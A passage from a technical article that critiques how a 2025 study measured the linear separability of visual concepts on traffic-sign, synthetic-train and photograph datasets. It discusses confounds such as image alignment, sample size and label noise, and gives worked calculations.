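| black symbol | 5,611 | 1,696 |
| circular | 5,058 | 1,524 |
| pole | 3,413 | 863 |
| triangular | 3,313 | 999 |
| blue | 2,138 | 686 |
| black bar | 870 | 251 |
| red ground | 377 | 109 |
| speed-80 symbol | 348 | 102 |

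The labels describe the image, not just the type of sign. Of the labelled training images, 2,138 are labelled blue, but at most 1,600 show one of the eight types of blue mandatory sign. At least 538 images of other signs are therefore labelled blue, possibly because of the sky behind the signs.

The ten concepts also overlap. Almost every sign that is not triangular is circular, so a linear model that can read one shape can read the other with its weights negated. The average over the ten concepts therefore counts a single cue almost twice.

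### Published results for simple classifiers

Neither benchmark paper reports results for a linear classifier on raw pixels alone. The organisers' baselines use histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which divide an image into small cells and record the strength of edges in each direction within each one. Computing HOG features is non-linear, so the baseline results are not separability scores. They also measure how well a classifier chooses among 43 types of sign, not how well it detects the presence of a concept.

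| Method | Input | First stage (2011) | Final stage (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | HOG | 72.8–73.9% | not reported |
| Linear discriminant analysis | HOG | 94.5–96.3% | 92.3–95.7% |
| Multi-scale convolutional network | pixels | 98.97% | 98.31% |
| Human participants, average | images | different test set | 98.84% |

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new image the label of the most similar training images. Linear discriminant analysis is a linear classifier that computes its weights from each class's average and the variation the classes share. LeCun (2011), in *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks*, describes the convolutional network as learning its own features at every level, whereas the baselines rely on hand-designed ones.

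The linear classifier does well because HOG records where in the frame each edge lies. It rarely confuses round signs with triangular ones. Its errors mostly fall within groups of similar signs, such as speed limits, where only the number differs. The nearest-neighbour classifier makes the same kind of error much more often. In the first stage it recognised 98.8% of the signs with a unique appearance, but only 61.4% of speed limits and 53.8% of danger signs.

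These results make it plausible that a linear model on pixels reads "triangular" far better than "speed 80". But the final stage used about 39,000 training images, whereas the probes in the 2025 study had 500.

### Simple colours and shapes

If the concepts are close to the pixels, the model needs only a few colours in a few places. Colour suits a linear model well. For example, a weighted sum can subtract the average of a pixel's green and blue values from its red value. The result is zero for white, grey and black, and positive for red. Dimmer light makes it smaller but does not change its sign.

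This sum is not enough for "red ground", because 4,710 of the 8,600 labelled training images have a red border. The model has to measure red inside the border, so it depends on the sign being in the expected place. Detecting "blue" depends less on position, because no German sign in the dataset has a blue border.

One could test the role of colour by converting every image to greyscale and repeating the measurement. A linear model on grey pixels is a special case of a linear model on colour pixels, so removing colour cannot raise the best accuracy a linear model can reach. It can still raise the measured score, because a model with a third as many inputs has fewer weights to learn from the same 500 images. A second test could keep only the average red, green and blue of each image. If these three numbers alone give a high score for a concept, the model does not need information about the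 sign's shape.

Converting the images to greyscale should lower the scores for "blue" and "red ground" most, and those for the two shapes least. The competition offers some support for this. Most entries used HOG features, which contain no colour, and they tended to mistake blue mandatory signs for speed limits. The convolutional network used colour in the first stage and made almost none of these mistakes. But its designers later built better networks that did not use colour, so colour is not essential to a model that can compute non-linear features.

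### Centring and cropping

A linear model ties each weight to one spot in the frame, so it can recognise a shape only if the shape appears in the same place across images. The images are cropped around the signs, so after resizing to the 128 × 128 pixels that the study's network takes, most signs fill the middle of the frame and one set of weights can fit them.

The alignment is not perfect, because the minimum margin makes small signs fill less of the frame. A sign 15 pixels wide with a five-pixel margin on each side fills 60% of the width, while a sign 100 pixels wide with 10-pixel margins would fill 83%. At the network's input size, the two signs would be 77 and 107 pixels wide.

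The direct test is to move and rescale each sign at random in both the training and test images. In the extreme case, a sign is equally likely to be anywhere and wraps around the edges, like the square and the line in the small images. The same averaging argument then holds for each colour separately. A fitted model gains nothing from weighting a colour differently at different pixels, so it can use only the total amounts of red, green and blue. It could still read "blue" from these totals, but it could read "triangular" only to the extent that the totals differ between triangular signs and others.

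For this test, the crops leave little room to move a sign, so the experimenter would have to cut it out along its box and paste it onto a larger background. Every image, with or without the concept, should go through the same procedure so that the pasted edges don't become a cue. The boxes also allow the opposite test, cropping every image exactly to its box. If the score rises, imperfect alignment was lowering it.

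Cropping also reduces the number of inputs. A GTSRB image at the network's input size has 49,152 values, about a third as many as a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. In the simplified case of a fixed pattern in independent noise, a pattern that scores 0.84 with 500 training images at 128 × 128 pixels would score only 0.72 at 224 × 224. The true effect is probably smaller because real pixels are correlated, but a fair comparison between datasets would use one image size.

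### Sign types that give the concept away

Some of the ten concepts occur in only a few types of sign. Only the stop and no-entry signs have a red background. *GTSRB Visual Key* (Johns, 2025) lists two types with the number 80, the 80 km/h limit and the sign that ends it. A model can predict such a concept by learning what those few signs look like, without learning a general rule for it.

The average images of the 43 types of sign are points in a space of 49,152 dimensions. Unless these points lie in an unusually flat arrangement, a hyperplane can separate any group of them from the rest. If the images of each type also cluster tightly around their average, a linear model can read every concept that depends only on the type of sign, including a meaningless one such as "has an odd number in the dataset's list of types".

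One control for this is to assign the 43 sign types at random to two groups, the same sizes as a real concept's groups, and train the linear model to predict the group. If random groups score about as well as the real concept, the high score reflects how distinct the sign types are. The AlphaZero researchers used random concepts for a similar purpose with their probes.

Another control is to hold out whole types of sign. For "triangular", the model could train on some triangular types and be tested on the others. It should still succeed if it has found a general cue for triangles, but fail if it has memorised individual signs. The test is much weaker for "red ground", because only stop signs and no-entry signs have one. The model would have to learn the concept from one type and recognise it in the other, and a failure could mean only that one type is too few to learn from.

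The score also depends on which images are used as negative examples. Of the 8,252 training images without the speed-80 symbol, 1,400 (17%) show one of the seven types of sign with a different number. If the negative examples were a random sample of the 8,252 images, a model that detected every sign with a number but could not distinguish between numbers would be right on all the positive examples and 83% of the negative ones, an accuracy of 91.5%. If all the negative examples were other speed limits, the same model would score 50%. The study does not state how the negative examples were chosen.

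### Frames of the same sign

Near-duplicate images can also inflate a score. If one frame of a sign is in the training set and the next frame is in the test set, their pixel values differ only slightly, so their weighted sums are nearly the same. A model that has fitted the first frame will usually classify the second correctly, even if it has learned nothing that carries over to other signs.

A random split would make this almost unavoidable. For example, 350 images with a concept might be split at random into 250 for training and 100 for testing. If a test image has five other frames of the same sign among the 350, the chance that none of them is in the training set is about 0.2%. Stallkamp and colleagues warned about this in 2011, noting that an earlier result of 95.5% on Spanish signs came from a random split that may not have kept images of the same sign together.

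The 2025 study probably avoided the problem, because its hand labels cover separate samples from the official training and test sets, which share no physical signs. But the paper does not state which images the linear model was trained and tested on, so this is not certain. Computing the score twice, once with a random split and once with a split by track, would test for the problem. Running a nearest-neighbour classifier on both splits would also help, because it benefits from near-duplicates more directly than a linear model does.

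Even with a clean split, there are fewer independent test cases than images, because several images can show the same sign. In the final competition, a single overexposed right-of-way sign accounted for more than 15% of the errors of the winning group of networks. For an accuracy of 0.84 on 200 images, the usual standard error is 0.026. If those images showed only 20 signs, and the model got either all or none of each sign's images right, the standard error would be 0.08. Repeating the test on new samples helps little, because a balanced test set of 200 needs 100 images of the speed-80 symbol and the labelled test images contain only 102.

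### What the average may hide

"Pole" and "speed 80" are hard to call less abstract than "dog", one of the ten objects that average 0.63 on Places365. A pole is an object, like a dog, in the same middle tier of the usual hierarchy. The meaning of "80" on a sign depends on a convention about numerals and a traffic law. If abstraction in this sense determined the score, these two concepts should score no higher than the Places365 objects.

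The two concepts probably differ in the computational sense. The digits of a speed limit sit in nearly the same place on every sign, in black or grey on white, so a fixed set of weights may be able to detect them. The visible part of a pole is mostly a thin strip in the margin below the sign. It can be darker than the sky behind it or lighter than trees, and the same reversal of contrast limited the accuracy on the bars.

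"Pole" also depends more than the other concepts on which signs are in the sample. Both labelled sets contain the same number of images of each type, yet a pole is visible in 39.7% of the training images and 33.4% of the test images. For "triangular", the shares are 38.5% and 38.7%. A model could therefore learn backgrounds that happen to appear with poles in the training images but not in the test images.

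The average of 0.84 could come from seven concepts at 0.95 and three, perhaps "pole", "speed 80" and "black bar", at 0.58. The colours and shapes of traffic signs would then be easy to read, and the other three concepts would be as hard to read as those in the photographs. De Sousa Ribeiro and his co-authors have released their concept labels and the images are public, so anyone can compute the ten scores separately.

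## Synthetic trains: a score of 0.52

The synthetic trains have the lowest score in the 2025 study, 0.52, and are the only one of its six datasets drawn by a computer program. Their labels follow by rule from the program's record of what it drew, whereas people labelled the traffic signs by eye. Human labelling mistakes therefore cannot explain why the trains' score is so close to chance.

### What the images contain

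De Sousa Ribeiro, Krippahl and Leite (2020), in *Explainable Abstract Trains Dataset*, introduced the dataset, known as XTRAINS, for testing methods that explain the outputs of neural networks. It has 500,000 images of 152 × 152 pixels. Each shows a locomotive and one to four wagons in front of a random piece of a landscape photograph. The generator varies almost everything else about the train:

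| Feature | Variation |
|---|---|
| Wagon length | 24 pixels (two thirds of wagons) or 34 pixels |
| Wagon outline | six wall shapes, five roof types |
| Cargo | none, or up to three copies of one of eight shapes, in four sizes |
| Wheels | four sizes, with two to four visible per wagon |
| Position | random, but with the whole train in view |
| Tilt | up to 30° either way, with a standard deviation of 9° |
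| Noise | up to 10% of the train's pixels missing |

Because the backgrounds are random, they don't help a classifier predict the labels. In ordinary photographs, a ship usually appears with water, which a classifier can use to predict the label without recognising the ship.

### From a circle to a Type B train

The dataset comes with an ontology, a formal set of definitions that link its concepts. For example, a wagon with at least one circle inside is a passenger car, a train with two passenger cars is a passenger train, and every passenger train is a Type B train.

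The 2025 study mentions only this route, but the full ontology has others. A train with a single passenger car is also a passenger train if that car is a long wagon. A train without circles can also be Type B if at least two of its wagons carry other shapes and it has either three wagons or two long ones.

Each image has 39 yes-or-no labels and eight numbers. The generator records some of these attributes directly, such as the number of wagons, and a reasoning program derives the others from the definitions. The drawing therefore determines every label, although missing pixels could occasionally hide a detail. Convolutional networks recognise each of the three train types with about 99% accuracy, so missing pixels rarely matter for those labels.

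### What probes find in networks trained on the same images

Those three networks come from *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, 2021), which uses probes to connect a network with the concepts of an ontology. Each network learned to recognize one train type from 25,000 images, without the ontology or any other label. The researchers then trained probes for the same eleven concepts that the 2025 study used. Each probe used 800 images for training, 200 for validation and 1,000 for testing, and the results are averages over 20 repetitions.

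They expected a network to represent the concepts relevant to its task. They formally defined a concept as relevant to a train type if some set of facts does not determine the type on its own, but does once the concept is added without contradiction. For example, knowing that a train is a freight train does not determine whether it is Type B, but also knowing that it is a long train does, so "long train" is relevant to Type B.

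For each network, the table gives probe accuracies for the four relevant concepts that de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite could read best, so a typical relevant concept would score lower.

| Network's task | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Type A | reinforced car 0.995, empty train 0.994, war train 0.972, freight wagon 0.937 |
| Type B | freight wagon 0.968, long train 0.967, freight train 0.952, passenger train 0.949 |
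| Type C | rural train 0.982, long wagon 0.981, mixed train 0.948, freight wagon 0.946 |

Non-relevant concepts were usually harder to extract. "Open-roof car", which is relevant to none of the three types, could not be extracted from any of the networks. "Long train" was an exception in the Type C network. The researchers attribute this to a bias in the data, since most Type C trains are long. The definitions explain part of the bias, because a mixed train, one of the two kinds of Type C train, needs an empty wagon, a passenger car and a freight wagon, and any train with three wagons is long.

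De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite later fitted linear classifiers to single units of the Type A network and averaged the accuracy of the best 20 units for each concept (*On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, 2025). Four relevant concepts scored between 0.97 and 0.99. The non-relevant ones scored 0.60 ("long wagon"), 0.61 ("open-roof car"), 0.67 ("long freight train") and 0.84 ("mixed train"). "Mixed train" may score higher than the other non-relevant concepts because every mixed train has a passenger car, which the network detects.

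The two lowest figures may be no better than chance. The network has about two million units, and the experiment compared them on 400 images. If the reported accuracies come from the same images used to pick the best 20 units, the best 20 of two million independent units with no information would average about 0.61 by chance.

The 2025 study's probes also did worse on non-relevant concepts, so probe accuracy on these images depends heavily on the network. "Long wagon" reaches 0.98 in the Type C network, but single units of the Type A network barely register it. Its separability score would be the same for both, because the score is computed from raw pixels. A failed probe also does not mean that a concept is abstract. An open roof is a simple visible feature, but the networks did not need to represent it.

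### Whether 0.52 differs from chance

The linear model scores only 0.02 above guessing. Whether luck could explain that difference depends on how many predictions were averaged. If the linear model had the same test sets as the probes, with 1,000 balanced images for each of the eleven concepts, the standard error for one concept would be 0.016.

The standard error of the average depends on how correlated the eleven results are and on whether the study averaged over five runs, as it did for its probes.

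| Assumption | Standard error | 0.02 in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven identical results, one run | 0.016 | 1.3 |
| Eleven identical results, five independent runs | 0.007 | 2.8 |
| Eleven independent results, one run | 0.005 | 4.2 |
| Eleven independent results, five independent runs | 0.002 | 9.4 |

It is more realistic to assume the eleven results are independent, because each concept needs its own balanced set and there are 500,000 images to draw from. With one run, even an unrounded score of 0.515 would then be about three standard errors above chance, so the linear model probably did slightly better than guessing on average.

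This need not hold for every concept, since one concept at 0.72 and ten at 0.50 would give the same average. "Long train" could plausibly score higher because a long train has less room to move within the frame, so its pixels are more likely to reach certain places.

### Counting and relations

Many of the train concepts are abstract because they depend on counting wagons or combining their properties. But four of the eleven only require the train to have one wagon of a certain kind: a freight wagon, a long wagon, an open-roof car or a reinforced car (one with two walls on each side). If counting and combining were the only difficulty, a linear model should read these four much better than the rest.

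The average score of 0.52 rules out the idea that only the counting and relational concepts were hard. Over eleven concepts, it means a total advantage over guessing of 11 × 0.02 = 0.22. Even if the other seven concepts were exactly at chance (0.5), the four simple ones would average only 0.555, or about 0.57 if the score was rounded down from just under 0.525.

Counting can be easy for a linear model. Suppose every train has three short wagons in fixed places on a plain background, and each wagon is empty or contains a circle or a square, always drawn the same way. A linear model can choose its weights so that each circle adds 1 to the sum, while squares and empty wagons add nothing. With a threshold of 1.5, it recognises every passenger train.

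The concept "mixed train" is harder. Under the same conditions, a mixed train has one empty wagon, one with a circle and one with a square. One group of three mixed trains has the orders empty–circle–square, circle–square–empty and square–empty–circle. A second group has three trains that are not mixed, one with only empty wagons, one with only circles and one with only squares. In both groups, each wagon position is empty once, holds a circle once and holds a square once, so the three images add up, pixel by pixel, to the same total. So, as with the horizontal and vertical bars, no linear model can classify all six trains correctly.

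So even in the simplest layout, some of the train concepts have no perfect linear rule, while others become easy. The single score of 0.52 covers both kinds.

### Parts that move and change size

A linear model could also fail because the wagons' positions change from image to image. When a train is tilted by 9°, a point 50 pixels along it shifts up or down by about 8 pixels, while most wagon walls are only one pixel thick. A weight applied to a wall pixel in one image will usually be applied to a background pixel in the next.

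If the position were completely random, the averaging argument for small images would apply, and a fitted model could use only the total brightness of each colour, which is a very weak cue here. Suppose that an extra wagon adds 100 black pixels to a background of medium brightness. The average brightness of the 23,104 pixels then falls by about 0.2% of the full range. If the backgrounds' average brightness has a standard deviation of 15% of the range, a brightness threshold would detect the extra wagon with an accuracy of only 50.3%.

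Movement would therefore be enough to produce a score near chance, even for a concept as concrete as "long wagon". The reported score is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it. One could test it with the adjustable image generator that de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues released with the dataset. Fixing the position, tilt and sizes while keeping the definitions would show how much of the difficulty comes from the variation.

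### Too few training images

The linear model may have had too little data to find a useful rule. Each image has 152 × 152 × 3 = 69,312 input values, so if the model had 500 training images, as the probes did, it had to learn almost 139 weights per image.

A linear model can score near chance even when the best linear rule is much more accurate. In the simplified case of a fixed pattern in independent noise, a score of 0.52 with 500 images corresponds to a best linear accuracy of about 0.78. With 25,000 images, the number each network learned from, the linear model would score about 0.63 in this case. Real backgrounds are not independent noise, so these numbers show only that such a gap is possible.

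The 2021 paper shows that small training sets limit the accuracy of other models too. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained convolutional networks directly on the images to recognise the relevant concepts, choosing among 22 designs and using up to about 1,000 labelled images. These networks were typically less accurate than the probes, especially with few training images. Convolutional networks are non-linear and can recognise a shape wherever it appears, so a lack of data can limit even a model that suits the task. The experiment does not show how much a linear model would gain from more images.

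The published score does not show whether the model had too few images or was hindered by the movement of the parts, and the two may well act together. Keeping the trains in one place would make the difference between the classes more consistent, so a linear model would have a better rule to learn and need fewer images to learn it. An experiment would have to vary both factors, using fixed and moving trains and training sets of, say, 500, 25,000 and 250,000 images. If the score for moving trains stayed near 0.52 at every training-set size while the score for fixed trains rose, the movement would be the main cause. If both rose steadily, the small training set would explain much of the low score. XTRAINS is unusually well suited to this experiment because its labels take no extra work to produce.

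## Colours, textures and objects in photographs: scores from 0.58 to 0.63

The remaining four datasets in the 2025 study contain ordinary photographs. Their scores differ by at most 0.05, although their concepts range from a colour to the cut of a skirt.

| Dataset | Score | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 0.63 | airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck |
| CUB | 0.63 | needle-shaped bill, hooked seabird bill, striped head, duck-like shape, red eye, red throat, red crown, white crown, yellow breast, yellow belly, blue belly |
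| ImageNet | 0.59 | green, red, yellow, furry, shiny, wet, wooden, spotted, striped, rectangular, round |
| DeepFashion | 0.58 | bodycon, maxi, midi, moto, pencil, skater, hooded, racerback, strapless, faux leather, graphic |

### Objects above colours

The ImageNet attributes have a lower average score than the ten object categories, 0.59 against 0.63. If the score followed the usual hierarchy of image content, which puts colours, textures and shapes below objects, the attributes should score higher. Only the averages are public, so "dog" may still score below "green".

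Luck in the choice of test images probably does not explain the difference. Calculated as before from the probes' test sets, the standard error of one run is 0.015 for the ImageNet average and 0.005 for the Places365 one. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{0.015^2+0.005^2}\approx 0.016,$$

and the gap of 0.04 is about 2.6 times as large. Rounding weakens the case a little, because the true gap could be as small as 0.03. CUB has the same score as Places365, but with only 100 test images per concept its lead over ImageNet is just 1.9 standard errors.

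These figures don't account for uncertainty from the choice of concepts. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues picked the eleven ImageNet attributes at random from a collection of 25. If the scores of single attributes had a standard deviation of 0.08, a different random eleven would typically move the average by about 0.02. The safest conclusion is that a linear model identified the colours and textures no better than the objects, which is enough to contradict the hierarchy.

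### The colour of an object and the colour of a photograph

The ImageNet labels describe an object, not the photograph around it. Russakovsky and Li, in *Attribute Learning in Large-Scale Datasets* (2010), asked online workers whether at least 25% of the object had a given colour. For textures, patterns and shapes, they asked whether the worker would describe the object as a whole that way. According to ImageNet's *Download the Object Attributes*, the workers judged only the part of the image inside a box around the object. A photograph of a brown dog on a green lawn therefore counts as not green.

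Suppose the object fills 20% of the frame and could be anywhere in it, so a linear model can use only the total amount of green. An object that just meets the 25% rule adds green to 5% of the frame. If the green share of the background is roughly normally distributed across photographs, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the best threshold on total green is right about 55% of the time. An object that is green all over would raise this only to 69%.

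A model could do better by giving the green values positive weights in the middle of the frame and negative weights near the edges, so that a lawn around the object cancels out. This works only to the extent that the objects share a position and size. Traffic signs mostly do, which is why a linear model can easily read "red ground" on a sign but not "red" in an ordinary photograph. The 2025 study does not specify whether the linear model received whole photographs or only the boxes. Running it on both would show how much of the difficulty comes from the surroundings.

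Objects, by contrast, have an advantage, since their surroundings often go with the label. Ships are usually on water and airplanes in the sky, so photographs of both tend to contain a lot of blue. Suppose that 70% of ship and airplane photographs are mostly blue, as are 20% of those in the other eight categories. If the negative examples come equally from the nine categories other than ships, the rule "blue means ship" is right on 70% of the ships and 74% of the negatives. With equal numbers of ships and negatives, its accuracy is 72%, although it cannot tell a ship from an airplane.

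*Probing the Probes* gives horses as an example of the same problem, because most photographs show them on pastures. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of their test images with random ones, accuracy fell significantly for every probing method they compared except one that uses outlines of the objects. Those probes worked on a network's activations. A linear model on pixels is even less able to separate a horse from its pasture, so backgrounds may account for much of the objects' higher score.

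The bird and clothing concepts do not fit the hierarchy either. Seven of the eleven bird concepts are the colour of one part of the bird, and a red eye fills a tiny fraction of the frame. If the size of the coloured area decided the score, CUB should score lower than ImageNet. The duck-like birds and the seabirds with hooked bills may raise CUB's average, because photographers mostly find them on or near water. The yellow breast and yellow belly often occur on the same bird, so the average may count one cue twice.

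Among the clothes, "maxi" and "midi" differ mainly in where the hem falls. A fixed set of weights can detect that only if every photograph shows the wearer at the same scale. A racerback is a cut of the back of a top, so a photograph taken from the front doesn't show it.

### Why a perfect fit on 500 photographs means nothing

Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem explains why a linear model can fit 500 photographs under almost any labelling. He proved it by counting how many labellings of a set of points a hyperplane can produce. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines his argument, which adds one point at a time.

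Let C(n, d) be the number of ways in which hyperplanes through the origin can split n images of d values each. Take one of these splits and add a new image. If some hyperplane that produces the split also passes through the new image, a slight tilt puts the image on either side, so the old split gives two new ones. If no such hyperplane exists, the old split gives only one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so C(n, d − 1) of the old splits are of the first kind. The total is therefore

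$$C(n+1,d)=C(n,d)+C(n,d-1).$$

A single image has two possible labels, and while the number of images is no larger than d, each new image doubles the count. The solution is

$$C(n,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k},$$

which equals 2ⁿ, the number of all possible labellings, whenever n ≤ d. A threshold that need not be zero acts like one extra dimension.

The theorem requires the points to be in general position, as *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) states. For fewer images than dimensions, this means no image is a weighted sum of the others. *Aspects of a phase transition in high-dimensional random geometry* (2021) notes that points drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet the condition with probability one. Photographs have whole-number pixel values and can have identical white borders, but 500 different photographs with 150,528 values each will almost always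 meet it. An exact duplicate with the opposite label would violate the condition.

The chance that a linear model can perfectly separate randomly labelled images does not fall to one half until there are two images per dimension, and in high dimensions it drops abruptly around that point. This takes about 301,000 images at 224 × 224 pixels and about 6,100 at 32 × 32 pixels. Even the smaller number is more than ten times the study's 500 images.

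Russakovsky and Li's results show that a classifier can fit its training images well but rank new ones poorly. For "spotted", average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the images with the attribute above the others, was 0.945 on the training images and 0.042 on new ones. Their classifier was non-linear and used histograms of colour, texture and shape rather than raw pixels.

### How much accuracy a small sample costs

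A held-out score avoids that illusion, but it still depends on how well 500 images determine the weights. The formula given earlier for a fixed pattern in independent noise takes a few steps to derive. It covers two classes with opposite averages, +μ and −μ, and noise of variance 1 in each of the d pixel values, so an image with label c is x = cμ + ε. As before, Δ is the length of μ and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying each training image by its label and averaging the results gives the weights

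$$\hat w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n c_i x_i=\mu+\delta,$$

where δ is the leftover noise, with variance 1/n in each of its d values.

For a new image, the model is right when c(ŵ·x) is positive. Given the weights, this quantity has a normal distribution with mean ŵ·μ and standard deviation ‖ŵ‖, the length of ŵ, so the accuracy is Φ(ŵ·μ/‖ŵ‖). The numerator is Δ² plus δ·μ, which is small because the noise in δ rarely points along μ. The squared length of ŵ is close to Δ² + d/n, because each of the d errors adds about 1/n. This gives

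$$\text{accuracy}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{\Delta^2+d/n}}\right).$$

*Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) distinguishes difficulty caused by the data distribution from difficulty caused by having too few samples. In the formula, the first depends on Δ and the second on d/n. The table shows accuracy for Δ = 2, where the best possible accuracy is 97.7% at every image size.

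| Image size | Pixel values | 98 training images | 500 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 54% | 59% | 93% |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 57% | 65% | 96% |
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 75% | 90% | 98% |

A concept that a linear model with the right weights would read almost perfectly can therefore score 0.59, the same as the ImageNet attributes. As d/n grows, the accuracy falls towards 50% while the best possible accuracy stays the same. *An Impossibility Result for High Dimensional Supervised Learning* (2013) analyses the same pair of classes with the best possible error held fixed. *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification* (2020) shows that for balanced classes of this kind, no method can asymptotically do better than averaging when nothing else is known about μ.

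The column for 98 images matters because some attributes are rare. Russakovsky and Li had 99 unambiguous images of striped objects, enough for a test set of 100 and 98 balanced training images. Of the eleven attributes in the 2025 study, only "furry", "wet" and "round" had the 300 positive images needed for 500 training and 100 test images. The ImageNet team later had another worker label the ambiguous cases, which reduced their number by almost 60%, so the released version probably has more positives. De Sousa Ribeiro and his co-authors still had too few images for some concepts.

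In Russakovsky and Li's own experiment, attributes with more positive examples scored higher. "Furry" had 1,274 and the highest average precision, 0.739. "Green" had 250 and reached 0.405, while "striped" had 99 and reached only 0.026. A random ranking would score about 0.016 for "striped", given roughly 6,000 negative images. Russakovsky and Li remark that fur is usually harder to learn than colour. The ranking may reflect the number of available images more than the concepts themselves, and the same may be true of the scores in the 2025 study.

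### What shrinking or enlarging the images does

Image size could also be why objects rank above colours. The 2025 study may have taken its pictures of objects from CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 × 32 pixels. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 6,000 photographs per category, more than enough for the test sets of 1,000.

If small images were enlarged to fit the network by copying each pixel into a 7 × 7 block, the formula would still apply with d = 3,072, not the network's input size. The copying multiplies every sum in the derivation by 49 and changes none of the decisions. Under the independent-noise model, a score of 0.63 with 500 images would correspond to a best linear accuracy of about 83%. For ImageNet photographs with 150,528 separate values, a score of 0.59 corresponds to 97.7%. The colours and textures would then be easier for a linear model to read from the pixels,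 despite their lower score.

Shrinking real photographs to 32 × 32 pixels before fitting the model would give the two datasets the same image size, but it should raise the score for "green" and lower it for "striped". Averaging each 7 × 7 block removes most of the noise and keeps broad patches of colour. It also blurs stripes narrower than the block into a uniform grey. A fair comparison would report the score at several sizes.

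Real photographs suffer less from a large d than the table suggests, because neighbouring pixels are similar. A common measure of how many independent values an image really has is

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_j\lambda_j)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where the λs are the variances along the principal axes of the noise, the uncorrelated directions in which it varies. For independent noise of equal variance, d_eff equals d. For the enlarged images it is 3,072. In real photographs a few broad variations, such as overall brightness or a light sky above dark ground, account for much of the variance, and d_eff is far smaller than the number of values. The same variations can hide a concept, however. If the cue for "shiny" is a brighter image, the ordinary variation in brightness is exactly the noise that the model has to overcome, and more training images do not remove it.

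### Linear classifiers on raw CIFAR-10 pixels

Published results on CIFAR-10 show how well a linear model reads objects when it has plenty of data. *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding* (2014) reports several classifiers trained on the raw pixel values of 50,000 images. There are more than 16 times as many images as pixel values per image, so a linear model cannot fit arbitrary labels, and lack of data should reduce its accuracy only slightly.

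| Classifier | Input | Correct, out of ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | raw pixels | 40.3% |
| Neural network with three layers | raw pixels | 49.1% |
| Soft-thresholding classifier, 400 learned features per category | raw pixels | 53.4% |
| Linear regression | convolution features | over 85% |

The last row comes from *Least Squares Revisited* (2013), which computes features by sliding small patterns over the image and recording how well each one matches. These convolution features respond to a pattern wherever it appears. The final step is linear in both the first and last rows, so the whole difference between them comes from the input to that step.

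These are accuracies for choosing among ten categories, where guessing is right 10% of the time, so they aren't directly comparable to a score for "is there a ship?". A rough conversion treats the linear model as ten detectors whose outputs are independent and normally distributed with equal spread. Under those assumptions, picking the right category 40.3% of the time requires each detector to be right about 72% of the time on a balanced test.

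If the 2025 study used CIFAR-10 photographs, its 0.63 is most of the way from 0.5 to what a linear model achieves with 100 times as many images. The independent-noise formula predicts a much larger loss, from a best accuracy of 72% to 56% with 500 images of 3,072 values each. The comparison depends on a rough conversion and an unconfirmed dataset, but it fits the expectation that a linear model needs fewer images when pixels are correlated than when they are independent. It also suggests that for objects, unlike the idealised patterns in the table, no amount of data would bring a linear model close to 97.7%.

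### Wrong labels

Labelling errors lower a score in a way that is easy to calculate when they are random. Suppose that a model is right on a share a of the test images and that a share η of the test labels are wrong, independently of the model's own mistakes. The model then earns credit for a right answer with a correct label or a wrong answer with a wrong one:

$$a(1-\eta)+(1-a)\eta=a-\eta(2a-1).$$

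The advantage over guessing shrinks by the factor 1 − 2η, so with one label in five wrong, a model keeps 60% of it.

Errors in the training labels lower accuracy in a different way. When the two classes have opposite averages, flipping a share η of the labels multiplies the estimated pattern by 1 − 2η but leaves the noise unchanged, so n training images are about as useful as n(1 − 2η)² correctly labelled ones. With 20% of labels wrong, 500 images are equivalent to 180, and the accuracy for Δ = 2 at 32 × 32 pixels drops from 90% to 81%, even when every test label is right.

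De Sousa Ribeiro and his co-authors found that 18.2% of labels in the bird dataset were wrong, averaged over eleven attributes. The error rate ranged from 12% for hooked seabird bills to 29% for striped heads. In 93.4% of the wrong labels, the attribute was marked as present when it was not visible. Of the 271 photographs originally labelled as showing a blue belly, 130 did not show one.

They also found that flipping 20% of the training labels at random lowered probe accuracy by an average of 9.3% relative to clean labels, and that accuracy fell much faster beyond 30%. Training on the original bird labels lowered it by 13.1%, although slightly fewer of them were wrong. The researchers attribute the larger drop to the fact that these errors mainly affect images labelled as positive.

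A simpler possible cause is errors in the test labels, since the paper describes both training and testing the probes with the original labels. For a probe that is right 78% of the time, an 18.2% error rate in the test labels alone would reduce the measured accuracy to 68%, a relative drop of 13%. Testing the same probes on corrected labels would show how much the errors in the training labels contributed.

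The study used the corrected labels in its experiments on birds, so the CUB score of 0.63 presumably rests on them. With the original test labels, the formula would turn that score into 0.58, the same as DeepFashion's. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe the DeepFashion labels as noisy but did not relabel them. An error rate like the one in the bird dataset would be enough to explain why the clothes score lower, even if a linear model reads the concepts equally well in both datasets. Relabelling a few hundred clothing photographs by hand, as they did for the birds, would make it possible to estimate η.

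## Datasets in which pixels reveal the label for the wrong reason

Wrong labels lower a separability score, but other flaws in a dataset can raise it. A linear model needs only a cue that correlates with the label, and the way people collect images can introduce one that has little to do with the concept. In the traffic sign example above, cropping and repeated frames might help a linear model in this way. Several studies have measured how well simple classifiers perform using such cues.

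### A model of early vision on Caltech-101

Caltech-101 is a set of 9,144 photographs of 101 kinds of object, such as planes, faces and flamingos, plus a category of backgrounds. Random guessing is right less than 1% of the time, and by 2008 vision researchers took scores above 60% as a sign of real progress. Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) doubted this in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* and tested a model that should have failed.

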